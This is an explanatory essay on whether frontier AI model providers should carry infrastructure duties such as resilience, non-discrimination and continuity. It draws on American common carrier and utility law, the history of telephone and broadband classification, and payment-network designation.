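# Reclassifying a technology from product to infrastructure, and what that changes for its oversight

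## What changes when a technology is treated as infrastructure

Governments oversee most technologies as products. Under this product treatment, sellers choose their customers and may stop selling when they like, while contract law, consumer law, safety rules and liability for defects protect buyers. For a few technologies, such as railways, telephones and electricity, lawmakers later added infrastructure duties because so many people and businesses had come to depend on the service. These are continuing obligations on the provider, such as serving customers on equal terms.

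Some lawyers and commentators now propose doing the same for frontier model providers, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, has described a future in which intelligence is "a utility like electricity or water". The legal scholar Ganesh Sitaraman takes up that remark in *AI as a Public Utility* (2026), a primer on what utility treatment would mean in law.

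### One model, two kinds of customer

Anthropic sells its Claude models through a chatbot subscription and through an API (application programming interface). The API lets companies connect their own software to the same models and build the output into their products or operations.

On 3 September 2026, one fault at Anthropic hit both subscribers and API customers. Anthropic opened an investigation at 13:26 UTC, found the cause within fifteen minutes and closed the incident at 16:23, according to status-page entries collected in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026). CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that a company spokesperson attributed the outage to an "infrastructure issue" affecting the chatbot, the coding tool and the API. Subscribers lost a few hours of a service they had paid for, and a refund would roughly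 make up for that. API customers lost a working part of their own services, which also affected the people using those services, who had no contract with Anthropic and may not have known that its model was involved. ChatGPT and Grok failed the same afternoon, though nobody has shown a common cause, so a business that kept one of them as a fallback may have found it down too.

How much such a failure matters depends on what the customer has built. OpenAI's product for hospitals lets clinicians summarise patient records in ChatGPT or inside Epic, a widely used electronic health record system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes the connection as read-only, meaning the model cannot place orders or change a record, and says clinicians must still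 check the underlying notes. An outage there would slow a ward down without stopping it. It would be much worse for a bank that used the same model in its fraud screening, or for a software company that had built its main product on it.

Product liability law deals with defects, so courts would know how to classify a case in which a model gave a doctor a wrong figure. But a model can work perfectly and still cause problems for those who depend on it. Its developer may spend too little on backup capacity, give one software company faster access than a rival, or retire at short notice a version that a bank spent a year testing.

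Those three situations call for different duties. Resilience is the ability to prevent, withstand and recover from failures and attacks. Non-discrimination means giving customers in similar circumstances the same access, price, speed and quality unless a difference is justified. Continuity means keeping a service available, or giving users an orderly way out, when its provider wants to withdraw it or becomes insolvent. A legislature can impose any one of these duties without the other two.

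A hospital can also use AI without depending on the developer. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that runs Qwen3-235B on its own premises, inside its Epic records system. Qwen3-235B is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer has published the trained parameters for others to run. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened the system to all departments, and 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it over five months. The developer cannot switch off the hospital's copy, and the hospital is responsible for keeping it running, so duties on the developer would do little for the hospital's patients. The case for infrastructure duties is therefore about hosted services, which the provider can switch off.

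### Five differences

| | Product treatment | Infrastructure duties |
|---|---|---|
| To whom the firm owes the duty | Its buyers, and people whom a defect injures | Everyone who depends on the service, including its customers' customers |
| When the duty applies | Mostly after harm, through claims and enforcement; safety rules also apply before sale | All the time, whether or not anything has gone wrong |
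| Freedom to refuse customers | Wide | Narrow: a refusal needs a justified reason |
| Freedom to stop | The seller may discontinue, subject to its contracts | The provider must first give notice, time or a way to move |
| Who supervises | Courts and general consumer or safety agencies, usually case by case | A standing authority that can demand information and order changes |

These are the two ends of a range, and most real regimes sit somewhere between them.

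*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) makes the main argument for acting early. It holds that rules set in advance will work better on AI markets than after-the-fact enforcement, as under antitrust law, partly because waiting gives the leading firms time to entrench themselves. It also argues that AI does not change too fast for such rules, because the structure of the supply chain stays fairly stable even as the models change quickly. That argument is stronger for some duties than for others. A rule on how much notice a provider gives before withdrawing a model can remain useful for several generations of models, whereas a fixed technical standard for backup capacity might be outdated within one.

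The freedom to refuse has the longest legal history of the five. In *Wolff Packing* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the freedom to choose whether to deal as what usually separates a private business from a quasi-public one. It is also the most awkward freedom to take away from AI providers, because they refuse some customers and requests on safety grounds.

### Common carrier, public utility, critical infrastructure

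People who want AI "treated as infrastructure" may have any of three legal statuses in mind. The obligations differ a great deal.

A common carrier must serve everyone on reasonable and not unjustly discriminatory terms. In *Off the Rails*, the legal writer Teddy Ray traces the American doctrine to its English roots. Under the common law, a business became a common carrier if it held itself out as serving the public generally and carried people or physical goods. Because travellers and shippers were easy to exploit, it then had a duty to serve everyone who applied and a strict duty of care. A person the carrier turned away could sue without relying on a statute. Congress has separately defined "common carrier" for communications law, and Ray stresses that this definition governs only that chapter of the code.

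Public utilities, which Ray calls quasi-common carriers, took on a similar duty to serve the public without discrimination in exchange for a franchise from the state, such as a legal monopoly or the power to take land for their networks. Full public utility regulation can go much further, controlling prices, entry, exit and investment, or requiring a firm to extend service to everyone in a territory. Railways were both common carriers and public utilities, since they carried goods and used the state's power to take land. Telegraph companies had the franchise and the duty to serve, but the Supreme Court declined to class them as carriers of other people's property.

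Critical infrastructure is a security category. The most common American definition, from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, covers systems so vital that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. *Critical Risks*, published by the Mercatus Center, a research centre generally sceptical of regulation, shows that officials have stretched this definition to sixteen sectors, which include cosmetics, vehicle paint, casinos and the country's office buildings. That breadth makes some sense because the category was meant to get companies and agencies to share information about threats. Congress added a binding duty only in 2022, when it gave the federal cybersecurity agency power to require firms in those sectors to report incidents.

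Having one of these statuses does not confer the others. A removals firm that offers to carry anyone's furniture is a common carrier even if it has dozens of rivals and no regulator sets its prices. An office block belongs to a critical infrastructure sector, but its landlord can still choose the tenants, within ordinary discrimination law. The Mercatus Center places data centres in the information technology sector, so much of the equipment behind AI services is already classed as critical infrastructure. That classification doesn't oblige anyone to sell model access to a particular hospital or keep an old model running. Legislators who want those obligations have to enact them separately.

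### "Affected with a public interest"

The first two statuses depend on the older question of when a government may impose special duties on a private business. American courts answered it in a dispute about grain.

In the 1870s, grain from the western states reached the east largely through Chicago, where steam-powered warehouses called elevators transferred it between trains and ships. An 1871 Illinois statute required elevator operators to get a licence, post a $10,000 bond, publish their rates and charge everyone the same, and it capped storage at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days. Munn & Scott, which had built its elevator with its own money in 1862, operated without a licence and charged more than the cap. A local court fined the firm $100. The firm argued that the statute took its property without due process of law.

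According to a case note from Oxford University Press, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Munn v. Illinois* on 1 March 1877, by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Waite started from Lord Hale, an English judge who had written about ports two centuries earlier. Hale reasoned that the owner of a port's only wharf could not charge whatever he liked, because his property had become "affected with a public interest" and was no longer purely private. Waite saw a "virtual" monopoly in Chicago, where nine firms controlled all fourteen elevators, agreed their prices every year, and stood in the "gateway of commerce," taking a toll from all who passed. Munn & Scott had built before the law existed, but in Waite's view anyone who entered such a business did so subject to later regulation.

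Waite also set a limit that bears on AI. The owner must submit to public control only while he keeps up the use, and "may withdraw his grant by discontinuing the use". *Munn* therefore supports price caps and equal treatment for current customers, but a duty not to withdraw abruptly goes beyond the case and needs its own legal basis.

Justice Field, dissenting, called the principle "subversive of the rights of private property". The U.S. Supreme Court later retreated from it for a time. In *Tyson v. Banton* (1927), a case on the resale of theatre tickets, the Court limited the language of *Munn* to the facts of *Munn* and held that a legislature could not make a business one of public interest simply by declaring it so.

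*Nebbia v. New York* (1934) ended most of the doctrine that states could regulate prices only in businesses "affected with a public interest". During the Depression, the price of milk had fallen below what it cost farmers to produce, and a state board fixed the shop price at nine cents a quart. A Rochester grocer named Nebbia charged a customer eighteen cents for two quarts, the lawful minimum, and added a five-cent loaf of bread for free. A court convicted him of selling milk below the fixed price. He argued that states could set prices only for public utilities and monopolies. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the dairy trade was neither, but upheld the conviction. It held that there was "no closed class or category of businesses affected with a public interest", and that "affected with a public interest" meant only that a government had an adequate reason to regulate. A law would satisfy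 due process if it was not arbitrary and its means had a real and substantial relation to its aim.

The Court also revisited *Munn*, observing that the elevators had not been a true monopoly but were well placed, and that much of the public found it "highly inconvenient to deal with others". This is close to what regulators now call substitutability, which is how quickly and cheaply users can move to another provider without losing an important function.

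Since *Nebbia*, due process has been a weak barrier to imposing special duties on an American business. Other constitutional limits remain, and free speech is the one most likely to matter for AI. Ray notes that courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects common carriers or constrains them. The harder question for a legislature is whether it should impose the duties, which the Court in *Nebbia* deliberately left to politics.

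### Judging by resemblance

Sitaraman's primer offers some help with that choice. It uses the term "networks, platforms, and utilities" for the businesses that have historically come under such duties, and finds that they tend to share three features. Many other activities depend on them. They provide services more than goods, so customers cannot stock up or buy second-hand, which gives the provider power. Competition among them is also limited, because one or a few firms may be able to serve the whole market most cheaply, the service may grow more valuable as more people join, or switching may cost too much.

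Sitaraman describes the historical test as "analogical", based on family resemblance rather than a checklist. Blacksmiths, slaughterhouses and insurers have at times met it.

Model access through an API fits the first two features well. A downloaded open-weight model, like the one in Yuksel's hospital, looks more like a good. Whether competition among model providers is limited is a disputed empirical question.

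Ray would object to the whole method. *Off the Rails* faults *Munn* for extending "public interest" to any property the public has an interest in using, and criticises later attempts to weigh lists of factors. Ray would go back to the two historical tests. A model provider carries neither passengers nor freight, so on that view its status would depend on whether the state had granted it something like a franchise. The disagreement is partly about who decides. Ray has the stronger argument when a court imposes duties on a firm without any statute, because the firm needs a rule it could have foreseen. A legislature makes its rule public before enforcing it, so it can reason by resemblance, provided it defines exactly which firms and services the rule covers.

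### The four layers

That definition has to begin with the supply chain, because "AI" covers several businesses. Narechania and Sitaraman divide it into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT is using an application. In 2024, that application used a model, GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made.

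Competition varies from layer to layer. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* notes that a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that chip production requires, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud. It describes the model layer as more competitive, and applications as competitive for now. *Intense Competition Across the AI Stack* (2025), by the technology industry's trade association, CCIA, finds strong rivalry at every level. That is hard to reconcile with ASML's position as sole supplier of lithography machines, but it is a serious argument about models and applications, where Sitaraman also sees competition.

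The model layer consists of data, models and the means of reaching them. Developers can often download an open-weight model from a public hub. But Narechania and Sitaraman point out that developers can reach a proprietary model only through its API, so whoever runs the API decides who gets access, at what speed and for how long.

A legal duty can fall on firms that are unable to fix the failure it is meant to prevent. If the law had required the makers of hospital or banking software to stay online when Claude failed on 3 September, those firms could have prepared a fallback, but they could not have repaired Claude. The fault lay with Anthropic or with infrastructure it relied on, though Anthropic named no outside infrastructure provider.

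## Telephone and broadband: moving a service into another legal category

American telephone companies at first resisted public duties by describing themselves as private firms that leased patented instruments. Courts rejected that description in the 1880s, and Congress made interstate telephone companies common carriers in 1910. Broadband later moved in and out of the common carrier category for more than twenty years because of a similar dispute over how to describe it, although the definitions in the statute never changed. An American regulator would have to apply the same definitions to an AI model.

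### Leased instruments

In July 1885, Theodore Haughey asked for a telephone at his farm outside Indianapolis. Indiana had just capped telephone rentals at three dollars a month. The Central Union Telephone Company, the local licensee of Bell's patents, offered him a limited service at that price, available only from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. on a line it could share with other subscribers. Haughey took the full service instead, at $33.50 a quarter. His contract put the rental of the instruments at $20 a year, well under the cap, and charged another $114 a year for labour, lines, switching and maintenance. The state prosecuted John Hockett, the company's district superintendent, for collecting the money, and the trial court fined him.

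In *Hockett v. State* (1886), the Indiana Supreme Court rejected all three arguments made by Hockett's lawyers. The first was that a state could not limit the price of the instruments because federal patents covered them. The court answered that a patent protects a discovery, while the physical things made from it remain subject to state law. The U.S. Supreme Court had already upheld a Kentucky conviction for selling a patented lamp oil that inspectors had condemned as unsafe.

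The lawyers also called the company a private enterprise like any other. The court held that the telephone had become "an indispensable instrument of commerce" and that the company was a "common carrier of news", like a telegraph company. Relying on *Munn*, it found that the state had complete power to cap the company's charges.

Central Union's last argument was about the meaning of "telephone". A full set contained a transmitter and a receiver, each of which engineers called a telephone, and the company's lawyers said the statute set a price only for renting one of the two. The court held that the word ordinarily meant the whole apparatus, and cited the company's own directory, which told subscribers not to let other people use "your telephone".

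### The duty to serve

*Hockett* was about price, but a Nebraska case from the previous year was about a company's refusal to serve a customer. The Nebraska Telephone Company had put a telephone in the Lincoln office of a lawyer, Joseph Webster, without giving him a directory of subscribers. When the directory came, he refused to pay for the time he had gone without it, and the company took the telephone away. Webster soon applied again and offered the usual price. The company turned him down, arguing that his earlier conduct had released it from any obligation and that he could use its public telephones nearby.

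In *State ex rel. Webster v. Nebraska Telephone Co.*, the Nebraska Supreme Court ordered the company to connect Webster, a lawyer, and said it could sue him for any money he owed. The company's poles stood in front of his door, and the judges thought no rival would ever wire the same territory, so a refusal would leave him without a telephone while competing lawyers had one. They found no reason for the company to refuse "except that it does not want to". Nebraska had no statute on the point, but the court held that it did not need one. A business that undertakes to supply a public demand of this kind "must supply all alike who are like situated".

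The Nebraska judges' reasoning goes further than the test Ray favours. Ray groups telephone companies with businesses that owe a duty to serve because the state lent them its power to take land. The judges mentioned the company's poles in the public streets, but they accepted that it had no special privileges under the state's statutes. They relied mainly on what the company had undertaken to do and on its practical monopoly. A court that followed them could impose a duty to serve on a model provider that had no franchise, but it would first have to find that the provider had a practical monopoly.

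Indiana's legislature wrote the same duty into a statute of 8 April 1885, five days before it enacted the price cap. Telephone companies had to supply all applicants "without discrimination or partiality", provided the applicants followed reasonable rules. Daniel Bradbury, an Indianapolis lawyer, then demanded full service for three dollars a month. Central Union said it would lose money at that price, and offered him full service for sixty dollars a year or a lower grade of service at the capped price. In *Central Union Telephone Co. v. Bradbury* (1886), the Indiana Supreme Court upheld an order for the full service. It added that telephone companies were common carriers "independently of any statute".

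### Licences from further up the supply chain

Some telephone companies said they were willing to serve but that their patent licences prohibited it. In St. Louis, the Bell Telephone Company of Missouri connected its exchange to Western Union but refused a rival, the Baltimore & Ohio Telegraph Company. The Bell company's licence from the patent owner in Massachusetts barred it from connecting any telegraph company without the owner's permission, and the owner had approved only Western Union.

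The federal judges split in *State of Missouri ex rel. Baltimore & O. Telegraph Co. v. Bell* (1885). Judge Brewer ordered the telephone company to connect the telegraph company. He reasoned that a company that opens a telephone system to the public must treat everyone equally, whatever the terms of its private licence. For example, it could not connect the doctors and merchants of St. Louis and shut out the lawyers. Judge Treat, dissenting, thought that a court could not order a licensee to grant something it had no right to grant, and that the telegraph company should have sued the patent owner. Brewer replied that a judgment in Massachusetts would not bind the company that ran the St. Louis exchange. Connecticut's highest court had taken Treat's side in an earlier case.

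Brewer did agree with Treat that if the exchange had refused every telegraph company, the Baltimore & Ohio could not have insisted on a connection. The duty he recognized was therefore one of equal treatment, which arose only once the exchange had opened the service to somebody. A legislature that wants a provider to offer a service it currently offers to no one has to impose a separate obligation.

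Six years later, in *State v. Delaware & A. Telegraph & Telephone Co.* (1891), a federal court in Delaware traced the restriction to a November 1879 settlement of a patent fight between Western Union and the National Bell Telephone Company. Bell took all the telephone patents, and Western Union received the sole right for seventeen years to use telephones in its telegraph business. The court held that exclusive right void as against public policy. A patent owner could keep an invention for private use, but after opening it to the public, the owner had to offer it to everyone in the same class on the same terms.

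AI services have a similar chain, because a cloud company or software firm may resell a model under the developer's terms. Under Treat's approach, a customer the reseller refuses would have to pursue the developer. Under Brewer's, the reseller could not use the developer's terms as a defence. A statute can avoid the problem by putting the duty on both the reseller and the developer.

### A new label and a withdrawal

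Central Union then tried describing its business another way. In 1886 it announced that it would stop renting telephones in Lafayette, Indiana, and would offer public toll stations, where anyone could pay for each call. It then refused to install a telephone in Susana Falley's hardware store, saying that it no longer rented telephones to anyone and so could not be discriminating against her. In *Central Union Telephone Co. v. State ex rel. Falley* (1889), the Indiana Supreme Court found that this would let the company escape the statute while giving worse service, perhaps for more money. The court called a telephone that required both people to walk to a station "almost worthless". It upheld an order requiring the company to supply her with a telephone at three dollars a month for as long as it carried on a general telephone business in the city.

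That condition left a way out, which Central Union had already begun to use. *Telephomania* (2014), a history of the early city telephone companies, recounts that after the court upheld the price cap, Central Union closed five of its 39 Indiana exchanges and moved the others to charging by the call. Within a few years, two-thirds of the state's exchanges had shut, including almost all in the south, and the state had lost half its telephones. An inventor named Sylvanus Cushman opened exchanges in some of the abandoned towns. Bell sued him for infringing its patents, and he shut down in 1888.

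The company's managers wanted other legislatures to take Indiana as a warning, so some of the closures may have been tactical. Even so, the state had capped the price and required equal service but had no power to stop the company from leaving, and the patents kept others from replacing it. The legislature gave in, and Uhle's *Statutes Relating to Telephone Companies*, a survey from the period, records that it repealed the price cap on 27 February 1889, five weeks after the Falley decision.

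### Federal law, 1910 to 1934

Cities did most of the regulation of telephone companies until about 1907, when states began to place the companies under regulatory commissions. In 1910, Congress passed the Mann-Elkins Act, which provided that companies sending telephone, telegraph or cable messages between states "shall be considered and held to be common carriers". Their charges had to be "just and reasonable", but they could charge different rates for different classes of message, such as day and night messages or press and government ones. The Act did not cover messages sent within a single state.

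The Interstate Commerce Commission, which already regulated railways, took on supervision. The new status also displaced some state law. In *Western Union v. Boegli* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Indiana could no longer penalise a company for delivering an interstate telegram late, because Congress had put telegraph companies under one national rule.

The Act did not stop AT&T, the head of the Bell companies, from buying its rivals. The federal government challenged the purchases under antitrust law, and on 19 December 1913 AT&T's vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, offered terms in a letter to the Attorney General, James Clark McReynolds. According to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, AT&T promised to sell its roughly 30 percent stake in Western Union, stop buying independent telephone companies whenever the Commission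 objected, and let independent exchanges connect to its long-distance lines. President Wilson wrote to McReynolds that he found it "very gratifying" that the company should volunteer. In *Interview with George Perkins, December 1913*, Perkins explained that an independent company that wanted to connect would have to supply the trunk lines to the nearest Bell exchange itself.

The promise about acquisitions in the Kingsbury Commitment did not last. *Monopoly Asserted*, from History of Computer Communications, describes how the Attorney General reinterpreted it in 1914 to let competing local exchanges merge, even into a Bell company. A second reinterpretation, in 1917, let AT&T buy competitors if it sold as many telephones to other independents as it acquired. Officials could make both changes without asking Congress because the commitment was a settlement with the executive branch. In 1921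 Congress released AT&T from the restriction and allowed such mergers under the Commission's oversight.

The Communications Act of 1934 moved interstate telephone regulation to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Title II of the Act governs common carriers, and three of its sections contain the central duties.

Section 201 requires a carrier to provide service "upon reasonable request" and, when the FCC orders it, to connect with other carriers. The carrier's charges and practices must all be just and reasonable. Section 202 prohibits "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in price, facilities or service, and any undue preference for a person or place. To apply Section 202, the FCC asks whether two services are alike, whether the carrier treats their customers differently, and whether it can justify the difference. A bulk discount can pass that test if it reflects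 lower costs, but a discount for a carrier's own affiliate is much harder to defend.

Section 214 controls entry and exit. A carrier needs a certificate from the FCC before it builds or acquires a new line. It also needs one before it may "discontinue, reduce, or impair service to a community", and the FCC must find that the public will not suffer. Congress added this rule on exit in 1943, nine years after it passed the Act. The rule fills the gap that Indiana had found in the 1880s, and it is the closest American precedent for a rule on withdrawing AI models. Section 214 also lets the FCC order a carrier to provide itself with adequate facilities, which is as near as the three sections come to a duty of resilience.

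### Transmission and computing

By the 1960s companies were selling computing over telephone lines, so a customer might dial into a distant machine to run a program or look up an airline seat. Providing the line was plainly a carrier's service, but nobody knew whether the computing was too. If it was, every data-processing firm would come under Title II. If it was not, telephone companies might use profits from their regulated service to undercut computing firms, or give those firms worse lines.

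The FCC worked on the problem in three proceedings called the Computer Inquiries. The first, opened in 1966 and decided in 1971, separated communications from data processing. The FCC classified mixed services case by case, according to which part was incidental to the other, but this became hard to determine as switches turned into computers.

In 1980, the FCC's second inquiry replaced the earlier test with a simpler distinction. A "basic" service offered pure transmission over a path that was "virtually transparent" to the customer's information. An "enhanced" service used computer processing to act on the content or form of that information, gave the customer additional or different information, or let the customer interact with stored information. An ordinary call was basic, while voicemail was enhanced because the caller left a recording that the subscriber later retrieved. The FCC also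 treated computing as basic if a carrier used it only to route and manage calls.

Title II applied only to basic services. Carriers that sold enhanced services also had to offer the underlying transmission to competing firms on the same terms they gave themselves, and AT&T had to run its enhanced business through a separate subsidiary. In its third inquiry, in 1986, the FCC began to replace the subsidiary requirement with rules on equal access. In *Is Uber a Common Carrier?* (2015), Werbach calls the division between regulated connectivity and unregulated services on top of it "a hallmark of modern communications policy".

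Congress put much the same division into the Telecommunications Act of 1996 under new names. "Telecommunications" means transmitting information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content of the information as sent and received". Offering telecommunications to the public for a fee is a "telecommunications service". An "information service" offers a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving, utilizing, or making available information via telecommunications". As in 1980, this category excludes computing that merely manages a telecommunications service. The Act allows the FCC to treat a company as a common carrier only to the extent that it provides telecommunications services.

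### Broadband changes category

Broadband combines data transmission with computer functions. In 1998 the FCC classified the transmission part of DSL, which carries internet traffic over telephone lines, as a telecommunications service. But in March 2002 it classified cable broadband as an information service and found no separate offering of telecommunications. It reasoned that cable companies sold customers a single integrated product, in which transmission came bundled with email, web hosting and the domain name system, which converts web addresses into numerical ones.

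Brand X, a small internet provider that wanted to use cable companies' lines, challenged the ruling, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 by six votes to three. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, found the word "offering" ambiguous, reasoning that a car dealer would normally be said to offer cars, but not engines. Justice Scalia, dissenting, compared the cable company to a pizzeria, which he said offers delivery even though it delivers only its own food. The *Chevron* doctrine of 1984 required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so the majority did not have to decide which comparison was better. The doctrine also allowed an agency to adopt a different reading later if it explained why. The FCC moved DSL into the information category a few weeks after the decision.

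The FCC then tried to impose common carrier duties on broadband companies without changing their legal category. In 2010 it adopted rules against blocking websites and against unreasonable discrimination in carrying traffic. A federal appeals court in Washington struck down both rules in January 2014. The court found that the FCC had reason to worry about discrimination, but that it could not impose common carrier duties on companies it had classified as something else.

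In February 2015 the FCC voted three to two to reclassify broadband. It observed that customers now got their email and video from other companies and used broadband mainly to reach them. It placed the domain name system under the exception for network management. Networks had become faster since 2002, but the decisive change was in how the FCC described what customers were buying.

Full Title II treatment would have brought in rules designed for a telephone monopoly. The 1996 Act had given the FCC a way to avoid that, called forbearance. The FCC must decline to apply a provision if it is not needed to keep charges and practices just, reasonable and non-discriminatory or to protect consumers, and if leaving it unenforced is consistent with the public interest. In 2015 the FCC forbore from 27 provisions of Title II and more than 700 of its own rules. The table lists the main choices.

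| Title II provision | Treatment of broadband in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Just and reasonable charges and practices (section 201) | Applied, but without setting rates in advance |
| No unjust discrimination (section 202) | Applied |
| Published price schedules (section 203) | Not applied |
| Complaints to the FCC (section 208) | Applied |
| Permission before discontinuing service (section 214) | Not applied |
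| Sharing network elements with rivals (section 251) | Not applied |

A broadband company therefore owed its customers fair treatment but could leave a town without the FCC's permission. People who object to "utility regulation" of AI often have price control in mind, and the 2015 order is good evidence that a regulator can leave price control out. But an agency that forbears can later reconsider, and broadband companies argued that they could not rely on the FCC's forbearance. The two sides also disputed how the order affected investment.

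The appeals court in Washington upheld the 2015 order in 2016. In December 2017 a new FCC majority, again voting three to two, returned broadband to the information category and removed the rules against blocking and discrimination. The same court mostly upheld that order in 2019. Under *Chevron*, it could approve opposite readings of the same words.

The court did reject the FCC's attempt to stop states from writing their own rules. California had passed a net neutrality law in 2018. Broadband companies had fought federal classification partly because they feared price regulation, but New York later imposed it, requiring them to offer low-income households a plan for about $15 a month. Another federal appeals court upheld New York's law in April 2024. It reasoned that the FCC had given up its power over broadband prices by choosing the information category, so federal law did not displace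 the state's.

The FCC restored the telecommunications category on 25 April 2024, again by three votes to two. This time it kept the licensing part of section 214 so it could exclude carriers with ties to the Chinese government. Nine weeks later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and they may consider an agency's view but need not defer to it.

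The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the FCC's order in August 2024 and set it aside on 2 January 2025. The FCC had argued that the information services were the things people reach over broadband, such as search engines and video sites. The judges held that broadband companies offer an information service too, because they give customers the capability to retrieve information "via telecommunications". In August 2025 several advocacy groups that had defended the order, including Free Press and Public Knowledge, said they would not take the case to the Supreme Court.

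After its 2002 cable ruling, the FCC changed the category of some form of broadband four times, in 2005, 2015, 2017 and 2024, while Congress did not change the definitions. *Loper Bright* makes another change by the agency much less likely, which brings more stability but leaves broadband in a category that Congress never expressly chose for it. Congress can still give an agency discretion in clear terms, as it did with forbearance. A legislature that wants a regulator to designate AI providers should therefore write the power and its criteria into the statute, because a regulator that extends an old definition to AI will have to persuade a court that its reading is the best one.

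### Could an AI model be a "telecommunications service"?

Suppose a hospital sends a patient's record to a model through an API and receives a summary. The provider sells access to the public for a fee, so that part of the definition fits. The rest does not fit, because the hospital chooses the record it sends but not the words that come back. The service is also meant to return something different in form and content from what the hospital sent.

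A hosted model fits the definition of an information service almost word for word, because it generates, transforms and processes information, and customers reach it over telecommunications. The dispute about broadband does not weaken this classification. The FCC and the Sixth Circuit disagreed only about the connection, and both treated the online services reached through it, which include hosted models, as information services.

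An API provider usually offers no transmission of prompts and answers that could be separated from the rest of its product, the way Scalia wanted to separate transmission from cable internet service. The cable company supplied the line to the customer's house, but API customers usually buy their internet access from someone else. A firm that only forwarded unaltered prompts to whichever model the customer named would have a better argument for separate treatment, but it would still have to explain why forwarding prompts is telecommunications when, according to the Sixth Circuit, broadband access is not. A telephone company that used a model to route its calls would come under the exception for network management, so its calls would remain a telecommunications service and the model's developer would take on no duty.

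David Lawrence, writing as policy director of the U.S. Justice Department's antitrust division, draws the same contrast in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* He describes telecommunications networks as "merely passive pipes", whereas a model itself produces content. He still finds part of telephone history useful. Bell once prohibited customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its lines. After the FCC began to dismantle that rule in 1968, new firms entered the equipment market, and customers gained answering machines and modems. Lawrence suggests that model developers could hold back applications in a similar way through restrictive licences. His comparison supports borrowing a particular duty from telephone law, even though the telephone category does not fit AI models.

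The FCC could not by itself require the provider of a hosted model to serve all comers on equal terms. If a hosted model is an information service, the 2014 ruling on broadband prohibits the agency from imposing that duty. Congress would have to write a new definition for model providers and attach the duties to it.

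## Payment networks: naming firms whose failure would spread

Under the Communications Act, any company that offers a telecommunications service to the public has the duties of a common carrier, so disputes are always about whether a service meets the definition. Payment law more often relies on designation, in which an authority formally places a named firm or system under special oversight. To do this, the authority has to decide what harm it is trying to prevent. American, British and euro-area law describe that harm differently, which helps explain why Visa and Mastercard come under this kind of oversight in Europe but not in the United States.

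### From bank card to shared network

The card that became Visa began as one bank's product. In September 1958 Bank of America mailed about 60,000 credit cards to residents of Fresno, California, and signed up local shops to accept them. Shoppers and shops all used the same bank. In 1966 the bank began licensing the card to banks in other states, so a customer of one bank could buy from a shop that used another. The banks needed common rules and a way to pass messages and money between them, and in 1970 they set up a jointly owned company to provide both. It took the name Visa in 1976. A rival group of banks built what became Mastercard. Both networks later sold shares to the public, although European banks kept ownership of Visa Europe until 2016.

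A typical card payment now involves two banks. The cardholder has a contract with the issuer, the bank that supplied the card. The shop has a contract with an acquirer, the bank or payment company that handles its card sales. When the customer taps the card, the acquirer sends a request through the network to the issuer, which approves or declines it within seconds. The network later calculates what the banks owe each other. The acquirer pays the issuer an interchange fee on each sale and recovers it from the shop.

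Neither the shopper nor the shop has a contract with Visa. If Visa's network fails, the shop loses the sale even though both banks are working normally. If Visa tells acquirers (the shops' banks) to drop a certain kind of merchant, the merchant can complain only to its acquirer, which did not make the decision.

### The American test: trouble spreading between financial firms

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Title VIII covers "financial market utilities", the systems through which financial institutions transfer payments or complete trades. It lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, designate them as systemically important.

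The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Authority To Designate Financial Market Utilities as Systemically Important* (2011) explains how the Council would use the power. A utility qualifies if its failure or disruption could make serious cash shortages or unpaid debts more likely to spread between financial firms or markets, and so endanger the American financial system. The Council must consider the value of the utility's transactions, its exposure to the firms it deals with, its links to other systems, and how its failure would affect markets, and it may add other factors. Designation requires a two-thirds vote that includes the chair, and the firm can ask for a hearing first.

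Some firms wanted numerical thresholds so that they could predict whether they would be designated. The Council refused, because the systems differ too much and a fixed number might keep it from designating a dangerous system. It can designate a new utility that is likely to become important, and withdraw the designation if the business never grows.

A designated utility must meet federal risk-management standards and undergo extra examinations and reporting, and it can face enforcement. The Federal Reserve may also give it an account. Title VIII does not require the utility to serve the general public or to limit its prices.

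The Financial Stability Oversight Council designated eight utilities on 18 July 2012, and none of them asked for a hearing. *Designation of Systemically Important Financial Market Utilities* (2012) gives the reasons. Two handle payments: CHIPS, which settles large dollar payments between banks, and CLS Bank, which settles currency trades. The other six clear or settle trades in securities and derivatives: the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the Depository Trust Company, the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation, ICE Clear Credit, the National Securities Clearing Corporation and the Options Clearing Corporation.

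CHIPS had only 52 participants, but it settled an average of $1.6 trillion a day. The Council designated it even though participants could also send payments over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's own system. CHIPS offsets payments against one another, so banks need only a fraction of the cash they would need to send each payment separately. In an outage, banks moving to Fedwire would need much more cash at once, and some might hold back their own payments until others had paid them. Similarly, a second AI model provider is a substitute for the first only if it has the capacity to take on all of the first one's customers at once.

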